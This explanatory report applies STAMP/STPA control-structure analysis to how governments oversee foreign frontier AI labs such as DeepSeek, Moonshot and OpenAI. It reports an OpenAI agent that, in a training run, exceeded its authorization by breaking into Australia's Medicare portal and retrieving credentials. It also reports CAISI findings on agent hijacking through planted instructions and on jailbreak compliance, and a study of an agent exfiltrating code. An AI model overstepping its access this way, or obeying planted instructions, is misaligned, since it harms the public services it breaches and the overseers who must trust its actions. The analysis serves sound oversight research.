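# Placing foreign frontier developers in models of national AI oversight

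## How control-structure models work and where foreign labs enter them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies, usually called labs, build them. Legislatures, regulators, courts and the labs' own managers share oversight of that work. Safety analysts can look for weak points in this oversight by drawing a *safety control structure*, a model of who controls whom in keeping a system safe. It is laid out in levels, with commands going down and information coming up. A national diagram has an obvious place for a lab that answers to the national regulator, but not for a lab in a rival country, even though people in the home country can use or download its models. The analyst has to decide whether and how to include the foreign lab.

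### Accidents as failures of control

The diagrams come from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed in the early 2000s. Older accident models describe an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) starts from safety constraints, such as the rule at the Bhopal chemical plant that water must not touch the stored chemical, and treats accidents as the result of inadequate enforcement of those constraints. STAMP therefore covers accidents in which every part works as designed. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal for them. The software treated these signals as touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

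That case appears in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses STAMP to look for hazards before an accident happens.

A country with one AI regulator and one domestic lab, whose chat model the public uses, would have a simple control structure. The regulator is a *controller*, which is a person, body or device that issues commands to keep a process within safe limits. The *controlled process* is the lab's development and release of models. The regulator's commands are *control actions*, such as a licence condition that requires testing before release or an order to withdraw a model. Test results and incident reports give the regulator *feedback*.

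The same pattern repeats one level down, where the lab controls the deployed model. Lab staff can filter, update or shut off the model, and they monitor its behavior through usage logs. The handbook puts users' prompts and the model's answers in a separate category for flows that are neither control nor feedback. A user's complaint to the regulator, however, is feedback.

Besides a goal and the means to act and observe, each controller needs a *process model*, its own picture of the process, which can be wrong or out of date. If a lab retrains its system after the regulator saw it tested, and the regulator believes the public is still using the tested version, its next decision will be about a version no longer in use. Leveson gives the case of plant operators, at Three Mile Island among other places, who commanded a valve to open and got a signal that it had, although the signal showed only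 that the valve had power. Similarly, a regulator told that "the filter is installed" may not know whether it works. Delay also causes trouble. Leveson points out that safety standards can take years to change, and the technology may have changed by then.

Two drawing conventions matter later for foreign labs. Height on the page stands for authority, so drawing a lab below a regulator means that the regulator can command it. An arrow means only that a channel for commands exists or will exist, and the handbook warns readers not to assume that the commands will be obeyed.

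STPA uses the diagram in four steps. The analyst begins by identifying *losses*, which are outcomes that some stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as patients dying because an attack has shut down a hospital's computers. The analyst then identifies *hazards*, which the handbook defines as system states or sets of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. In this example, the hazard might be that the deployed model gives users working attack code. The analyst inverts this statement to get the safety constraint that the deployed model must not give users working attack code.

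Once the purpose is settled, the analyst draws the control structure and asks how each control action could be unsafe. For example, the regulator might never issue the withdrawal order, might issue it when it would do harm or after the attackers already have what they need, or might lift it before the lab has fixed the fault. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons, such as an outdated process model, a late incident report or a lab that ignored the order, and turns them into requirements, for instance that the lab must report every retraining before release.

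Most evidence that the exercise is useful comes from industries other than AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a Google pilot on service reliability in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. This is Google's own account, and Google was examining systems it owns. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, still lists as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems at all.

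### Where the system stops

Every STPA begins with a *system boundary*, which separates what the model treats as subject to design and control from what it takes as given. The handbook says that the system is an abstraction and that the analyst decides where it ends. It recommends including the parts over which the designers have some control. For a nuclear power plant, the system would include the release of radioactive material but not the wind. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's.

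A *disturbance* is an influence from outside the boundary that the controllers must withstand but cannot control. The analysis still covers what lies outside the boundary, because the definition of a hazard includes a worst-case environment. The plant's engineers, for example, have to assume that the wind is blowing toward the town. Leveson also lists external disturbances among the sources of losses, along with component failures and bad interactions between parts.

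A foreign lab is harder to place in this scheme than the wind. The domestic regulator cannot order it to retest a model, which is a reason to leave it outside the system. But "some control" is a matter of degree, and governments can affect a company abroad. Unlike the weather, the lab's managers also react to what the government does. Where the system's boundary falls also depends on how the hazard is worded. "The domestic lab's model gives users working attack code" describes a system with one lab in it, while "Anyone in the country can get working attack code from a chat model" describes a much larger system, and no domestic regulator has authority over all of it.

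Leveson's best-known diagram, a general template for a regulated American industry such as air transport, has one column for developing a product and another for operating it. Congress and the legislatures are at the top of both. An analyst can add levels above them, because the handbook allows any system to be part of a larger one, and its example of a controller is air traffic control over "the national or international airspace". Leveson also says that an analyst may study one part of a structure and treat the rest as its environment, and she names competitive and time-to-market pressure as a stress on safety controls at every level. A foreign competitor could create such pressure, though the template has no box for one.

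### Boundaries in published work on AI

Researchers have applied STAMP to AI at several scales, mostly small. Rismani and colleagues analysed three products: a sepsis warning system for premature infants in the Netherlands, an automated insulin doser in Canada, and text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. Many of the image tools come from US companies, which are foreign to a research team in Montreal and Delft, but the team did not consider nationality when setting up the case.

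Other work draws the system boundary around a single company. Mylius studied an AI agent that might smuggle code out of the lab where it works, and defined the system as "the AI company", with the internet outside. His list of fourteen relevant entities includes the user, the human auditor and the code-review software, but no government or other developer. His central hazard is that the agent transmits sensitive data to "external entities". A rival lab could be one of them, but for his purpose it makes no difference who receives the code.

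Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, also limit their analysis to a generic frontier developer. They treat society as a higher-level stakeholder affected by the company's outputs. Stolen intellectual property, for example, is a loss to the company and may become uncontrolled proliferation for everyone else. They argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements. The narrow boundary helped them find a gap in published safety frameworks and enacted law, which name a controller with authority to expand a model's internal deployment but none with authority to reduce it. They concede that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly draw other boundaries and find other hazards.

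Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, come closer to the international problem but do not analyze it. Their overview shows control systems stacked vertically, up to regulators and legal systems, and also affecting one another sideways. They analyze only one loop in detail, with a human controller and a process that contains an AI, and declare the higher layers and sideways effects out of scope. In their list of causes, however, they write that a safety constraint may be missing because governments of different countries have different values and cannot agree on how much AI risk is acceptable.

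The tallest control structure covers the simplest technology, a rule-based program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) maps this structure with the help of city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups. The map runs from the caseworker through the aldermen and the city council to the Ministry of the Interior, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and it includes no foreign lab. The workshops did raise a small domestic version of the problem of placing outside developers, because a private contractor had built the program and civil society participants wanted to know what body the contractor answered to.

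*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book, covers both frontier AI and government. It was written by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Its simplified diagram has an agent, a user, the company's research and deployment arms, company leadership, and above them "society", meaning regulators, courts, insurers and public associations. The essay allows for more than one company, but includes only one society and no rival state. It also reports that Leveson's generic diagram, which has a national legislature at the top, was the starting point for some of the institute's risk modelling in 2024.

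None of these analysts drew a boundary that includes a lab under a rival government. That was sensible for most of them, since a model of a Dutch welfare office doesn't need to cover Chinese AI companies. But it leaves analysts of national frontier oversight without a worked example to copy.

### The foreign labs and three places to put them

The foreign labs that get the most attention from Western governments are Chinese. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 reasoning model, and Western responses since then are the fullest available record of how governments deal with such a lab. Other Chinese developers include Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, which makes the Qwen models; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM series; and MiniMax. All of these companies have released models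 with *open weights*, meaning that they publish the model's parameters for download and cannot recall them afterwards. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public US models by some months. The leading US labs also have stronger models that they have not released, so comparing public models may understate the gap.

Which labs count as foreign depends on which country the model describes. For China, the foreign labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which lead the field. For most other governments, nearly every frontier lab is foreign, whether American or Chinese.

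An analyst in any of these capitals has three main placements to choose from.

- **Outside the boundary, as a disturbance.** Domestic controllers take the foreign lab's releases as given and plan for the worst of them. Their main tool is *shielding*, which reduces the country's exposure to a foreign model without changing what the foreign lab does.
- **Inside, as a competitor.** The foreign lab appears beside the domestic ones, joined to them by sideways influences and not by commands. The analyst's main concern is *race pressure*, the incentive to cut safety effort or speed up release because a rival may get ahead.
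- **Inside a global model, as a controlled process.** Each lab sits beneath its *home state*, the government with direct legal authority over it. Other governments can then try to affect the lab's conduct by way of that state, through agreement or pressure.

Where a model places foreign labs may steer its readers toward domestic rules or toward international coordination. If foreign labs are outside the model, its designers can change only domestic elements, and there is no place for a treaty. A global model shows two governments in the same diagram, so readers can easily see when no channel connects them. Placing foreign labs as competitors could push readers either way. A reader who sees domestic labs under pressure from abroad might conclude that the country should loosen its rules to keep up, or that it should seek a deal to slow everyone down.

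*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article on the idea of an AI arms race, contends that race rhetoric has held back both domestic rules and international coordination, with governments everywhere professing support for responsible AI while deferring or diluting concrete constraints at home and in international forums. If that is right, a model built around competition could leave its readers with neither. However, the article's evidence concerns political rhetoric, and officials may respond quite differently to an analyst's diagram that marks race pressure as a hazard than to a speech about winning.

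## Listing the losses and the routes from a foreign lab to them

An STPA starts from losses, and most of the later analysis depends on them, including where the system boundary falls. This matters for a foreign lab because one lab can contribute to several losses in very different ways. Suppose an analyst wants to keep taxpayers' records from reaching a foreign government. An official might paste those records into a chat app that DeepSeek runs, and the tax office can prevent this by blocking the app. DeepSeek doesn't have to change anything, so it can stay outside the boundary as a disturbance.

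Anyone in the world could get help engineering a virus from a model that DeepSeek has published, even if one country blocked the app. An analyst who wants to prevent mass deaths from such a virus therefore needs a diagram that includes someone with influence over what DeepSeek publishes. If the loss would instead come from a domestic lab that skipped its tests to keep up with DeepSeek, the diagram has to show the two labs side by side.

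Officials also worry about losses other than accidents, such as a fall in US companies' share of the AI market. STPA can include these losses, but the analyst should list them separately from deaths and stolen records, because a measure that protects market share, such as quicker approval of domestic models, may make the other losses more likely.

A foreign lab can contribute to these losses by five routes. People in the country can send data to its servers, or they can download its open weights and run them domestically. Attackers can use its models. The effects of an accident at the lab can cross the border, and the lab's releases can put pressure on domestic labs. Someone in the country can interrupt each route, but at very different moments.

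### Data sent to servers abroad

When someone uses a foreign lab's app, or a program that connects to its model through an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), each prompt goes to computers that the lab runs or rents. The lab can store the prompt, and its home state may be able to demand a copy. For example, an employee who asks the app to summarize a contract sends the contract abroad, even if nobody intends harm and the software works as designed.

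The employer is usually the first who can stop data from reaching a lab abroad, with a workplace rule or a network filter. App stores and internet providers can block the service for a whole country if a regulator orders them to. All of them have to act before the data is sent, because no domestic authority can ensure that the lab deletes what it has received. A late block still protects whatever people would have sent afterwards.

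Because the lab runs the model itself, it can also repair a fault for all users at once or cut off a customer who is preparing an attack.

Running a foreign model domestically removes the route that sends users' prompts through the developer's servers. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 by running the published weights on cloud computers it chose. Its prompts therefore did not have to pass through DeepSeek's servers (CAISI, 2026). A diagram with one box for DeepSeek and one arrow to domestic users would not distinguish running the weights this way from sending prompts to DeepSeek.

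### Open weights running at home

Open weights are files of numbers, published with enough description of the model's design for standard software to run them. Anyone who downloads the files can run the whole model on their own machines without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot close their account or monitor their use. Other people can copy the files to their own sites, compress them, or retrain them for a particular purpose and publish the result under a new name. These copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original. A licence can forbid some uses, but enforcing it requires someone to find the offender and sue.

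Once a lab has published a model's weights, orders to the lab can no longer affect the copies people already have. A late order to withdraw a hosted model still prevents further harm from that model, but with open weights, an order that arrives even a day late only takes down the official download page. This limit applies to the lab's home state too. Beijing could order a company not to publish a model, but the company could not take back one it had already published. The remaining control actions all apply to others, such as the companies that host or use the copies and the operators of systems that an attacker might target.

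The time before a model's weights are published can be short. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in between, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the planned date. Neither body had any authority over Moonshot. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, and third parties can now run the model on their own infrastructure.

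The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to work faster and publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The proposal appeared in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). For Kimi K3, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen eight days before the planned publication of the weights. When a lab publishes weights on launch day, as DeepSeek did with R1, the assessment would come after others had copied the model and could only help people decide whether to install it. CNAS accepts that open weights rule out American control at the level of the model.

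Companies can at least remove a model they know they have. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly apt. Deleting a model takes none of the physical work of removing network equipment, but a model can be harder to find because a supplier can copy it into a product under another name.

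The first person who can interrupt this route is whoever decides to install the model, such as a company's IT department or a cloud provider adding it to a catalogue. Chinese labs publish little that would help them decide. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, nine of which had a result available at or before launch. Although the companies may have run tests privately, and the 857 models probably include many minor versions, a buyer on launch day would almost never have had a safety result from the developer to read.

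### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

Governments have begun to supply some of the missing information. CAISI's best-known evaluation dates from September 2025, and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

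The most useful result for this route concerns agent hijacking. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mail program, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in material it reads. CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. A company can suffer this loss even if it runs the model on its own servers and sends no data to China.

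CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. One US model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

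Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented these results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Three models from one company cannot support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. The announcement also mixes findings that bear on different losses. A high price or a low mathematics score is a reason to buy something else, while an agent that gives away passwords is a reason for a security rule. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the whole report would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices.

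The choice of models to compare is also a problem. Three of the four US models were closed, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between a closed commercial product and an open model, or one company's neglect of security training, and have little to do with nationality. A buyer who wants open weights would compare DeepSeek with gpt-oss. In scores that CAISI published in December 2025, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight capability benchmarks and lost only on the two cyber tests. The September evaluation also left out other Chinese labs and every lab from a third country. These objections weaken the claim that "American AI dominates" more than they weaken the hijacking result, which is too large for the choice of models alone to explain.

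CAISI's December publication complicates the finding about political narratives. It reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not directly comparable with the September ones because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions. They still suggest that an analyst concerned with foreign influence should ask which languages people at home use with the model.

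CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured capability and cost but not hijacking or narratives. The 12-fold figure therefore describes models from 2025, and an agency deciding about V4 would need a new test. But the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

### Attackers using a foreign model

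An attacker can choose any available model, and a rule about what domestic companies install does not bind a criminal in another country. If the model is a hosted service, the lab that runs it could notice the attack and close the account. If the attacker has the weights, the target has to be the first to interrupt the attack, for instance a hospital that repairs the flaw in its software before anyone exploits it. Police can act if the attacker is within reach, but usually after the damage is done.

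The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 indicates what such an attacker would get. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can make the target run any program. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

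The other part was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models finished six and seven times. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and the evaluators had given the model initial access.

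These scores may understate how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal compared with US models. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the offensive tasks. A criminal might well choose a weaker model if the stronger one refuses to help.

The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time. Once a closed US model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, software companies can start finding and fixing such flaws before the first open model can exploit them too. The time they have is getting shorter. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports an AISI analysis which found that the gap in cyber capability between open and closed models had shrunk during the year.

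There are fewer points at home where someone could intervene in a biological attack. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%, according to the CNAS report. A high score does not mean that a novice could make a virus, which also takes materials and laboratory work. A synthetic DNA company might be the first to notice something suspicious, when it receives an order.

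### An accident that crosses the border

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was a foreign lab to Australia, but under the authority of a close ally. It was training and evaluating an experimental, internal-only model without all the safeguards its public products have. One of the tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

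The model had trouble finding the spending figure. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) gives the company's account of what happened next. While still looking for the figure, the model found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI had not authorized any of this. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. Its review also identified activity affecting three other Australian public bodies, though the agents' attempts to get around access controls at one of them failed.

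OpenAI notified the Australian government of the breach 83 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Canberra time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. The company began that review after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

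Agency staff found the email the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. So OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to search its own records and another four to decide to write, and the Australian side added more than a week to the delay.

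The feedback was also wrong about credentials. The email stated that OpenAI had found no evidence that they had been accessed. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologized for the breach and the company's handling of it, and gave a fuller account that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An official who relied on the email to decide whether to replace passwords would have had a false process model for 18 days.

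In Australia, only Services Australia could have interrupted this route in time, by fixing the security hole before June or noticing the intruder that morning. The Australian government had no authority over a training run in another country. OpenAI could have stopped the agent earlier by restricting its internet access, and has since added network restrictions and more monitoring. The United States had legal authority over OpenAI, but OpenAI itself warned the Australian government. An analyst who assumed that an allied home state would pass on timely feedback would have been wrong here. A rival state might pass on less, depending on what channel the two governments have for reporting incidents.

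Australia now wants direct authority over foreign labs. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the planned regulator would enforce standards on every frontier company that wants to operate in the country, including a requirement to give rapid notice of incidents such as misaligned behavior. The government has not yet specified the penalties. The plan relies on labs wanting Australian customers, but an agent from a lab with no customers there could reach an Australian server just as easily.

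### Pressure on domestic labs

Race pressure can build even if only news crosses the border. The domestic regulator and the lab's board both have authority over how much testing a domestic lab does, so they can interrupt this route before the domestic model is released, which is earlier than they can interrupt any other route. But they may not notice that they need to, because reduced testing can go unseen until something fails, and managers may never describe it as a response to a competitor.

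The pressure on a manager to hurry depends partly on how small the lead over the rival seems, and estimates of that lead differ a good deal. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with US models that were about two months old. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on, and estimated a lag of about eight months. CNAS estimates that Chinese AI as a whole is three to twelve months behind.

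CAISI got its estimate by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these values to the results and converted abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

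CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them because V4 did badly on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's figure on one science benchmark, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. The disagreement seems to come mostly from which tests each side counts. DeepSeek's lead-time figure looks weaker than CAISI's, because a lab has an incentive to report the benchmarks that suit it.

The 2025 finding on cost is out of date. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US match in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. US labs now face a rival that is still months behind in capability but often cheaper than US models of similar ability, so the pressure on them may come more from price than from competition to be first.

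### Where someone at home can first intervene

| Loss | Route | First point of interruption at home |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government obtains confidential records | Data sent to servers abroad | The employer or agency blocks the service before anyone sends the records |
| A company's AI agent gives login details to an attacker | Open weights running at home | The buyer or cloud provider declines to install the model, or limits what the agent can reach |
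| An attack shuts down a hospital's computers | Attackers using a foreign model | The hospital or its software supplier repairs the flaw before the attack |
| Many people die from an engineered virus | Attackers using a foreign model | A DNA supplier refuses a suspicious order, after the attacker already has the model |
| A runaway agent breaks into a public service | Accident at a foreign lab | The service secures its server beforehand or detects the agent during the intrusion |
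| A domestic lab's poorly tested model causes serious harm | Pressure on domestic labs | The lab's board or the regulator holds back the release until testing is complete |

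## Checking what a government can command and observe abroad

Every point of interruption in that table lies inside the country. To act before DeepSeek trains or publishes a model, a Western government would have to influence a company in Hangzhou whose managers answer to Beijing. The analyst should decide where to place the lab in the oversight model by how much influence the government can exert, since a lab belongs below a regulator only if the regulator can command it.

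### Four conditions and a delay

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson borrows four conditions from control theory. To control a process, a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it and a way to observe its state. Drawing on experience in nuclear power, Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014) give almost the same list in *Safety management* and stress that all four conditions are necessary. A regulator therefore needs both the authority to intervene and enough information to know when to use it.

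The US government meets these conditions unevenly for DeepSeek. One difficulty is that American officials have had several goals: to keep federal data out of Chinese hands, deny computing power to China's military, protect the US lead and keep attack tools away from criminals. A measure that serves one goal may do nothing for another, so the analyst has to record which safety constraint each measure enforces.

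American officials can influence DeepSeek only indirectly, because none of them can order it to test or withhold a model. They can make chips harder to get, or the app harder to download, and hope that the company changes its plans.

CAISI can test the weights that DeepSeek publishes, but those weights don't show what the lab is training now, which tests it ran or what went wrong along the way. Officials could not easily learn this by visiting. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, American officials who check on restricted chipmaking machines in China need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort them. A lab's training cluster would probably be no easier to inspect.

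The government's process model therefore describes released models fairly well but the next model poorly. Even its description of released models can be disputed, as when CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far V4 Pro lagged.

A controller that meets all four conditions can still fail because of delay. Leveson distinguishes the time before a command takes effect, the time the process needs to change, and the time before the controller learns of the change. If the Commerce Department decides to ban sales of a chip, officials need months to write the rule, the lab keeps training with chips it already has, and officials see the result only when the lab's next model arrives late or on time. Leveson advises controllers facing long delays to act on predictions. For a lab that releases a major model every six months, a prediction one year ahead has to cover two generations of models.

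Some government measures change what a foreign lab does, while others only protect people at home. An analyst can tell them apart by imagining a user in a third country, such as Kenya. If Italy blocks DeepSeek's app, or a ministry bans it from official phones, nothing changes for the Kenyan user. If a chip shortage delays DeepSeek's next model, the Kenyan user has to wait for it too. A law that made DeepSeek test its models properly would also protect the Kenyan user, and lawmakers in several places have tried to write one that applies to foreign developers.

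### Laws that apply to foreign developers

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For a model with *systemic risk*, which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to withdraw a model.

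The EU AI Act gives regulators a person inside the Union whom they can reach about a foreign provider. *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, as published by RGPD, requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative before placing a model on the market. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and gives information to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office.

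The channel has a gap where DeepSeek is concerned. Providers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive there is. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, gives 37 billion and 14.8 trillion. C is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU threshold, and R1's additional training was small by comparison. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as systemic, but unless it does so, a lab in R1's position owes the EU a copyright policy and a data summary, with no one in the Union to answer for them. DeepSeek's later models are larger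 and may fall on the other side of the line.

A lab might also declare that its model is not for Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and a European company builds the model into its product anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. The provider's duties then fall on a company the EU can command, but that company cannot document how the foreign lab trained the model.

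The Commission also offers a voluntary code of practice as a way to show compliance. Its first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but no Chinese developer. OpenAI and DeepSeek are both foreign to the EU, but OpenAI has a large European business to protect. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly explained how its safety work fits the code as enforcement approached in July 2026. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and might have similar reasons to comply. DeepSeek has fewer, since much of its influence comes from weights it gives away.

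Whether American state laws cover a developer depends more on its compute and revenue than on its nationality. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and takes effect in January 2027. By the estimate above, V3 used about a thirtieth of California's compute threshold. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test because revenue from affiliates counts, including its online shops. Its coverage therefore depends on how much compute its largest model used.

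The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models that a developer had *distilled* from a frontier model, or trained on its outputs to copy its abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The act could therefore have covered a Chinese lab that saved on compute by copying. Later amendments brought it close to California's law.

South Korea has the most concrete test of presence. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of several thresholds, including total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, and a daily average of one million Korean users. The user threshold can apply to a company that earns little. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30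 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines.

It is unclear whether the US federal framework for testing models before release covers foreign models. An executive order of June 2026 called for voluntary access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of how the framework works. The answer may hardly matter for Chinese labs, because the threat behind the scheme applies to domestic developers. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and an October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, does not export its models from the United States. CAISI tested its Kimi K3 model through a service that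 Moonshot had already opened to the public.

### Italy's order to DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to try to command DeepSeek. It used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to companies outside the Union if they offer services to people inside it. On 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, the Garante wrote to two DeepSeek companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. It asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purpose and on what legal basis, whether they stored it on servers in China, and what data they had used for training. The companies had 20 days to reply.

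In control terms, this was a request for feedback. The Garante had a goal and legal powers, but it lacked a process model good enough to decide whether DeepSeek was breaking the law.

A day later the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The authority's head said he did not know whether his letter was the reason. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called this answer completely insufficient, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation.

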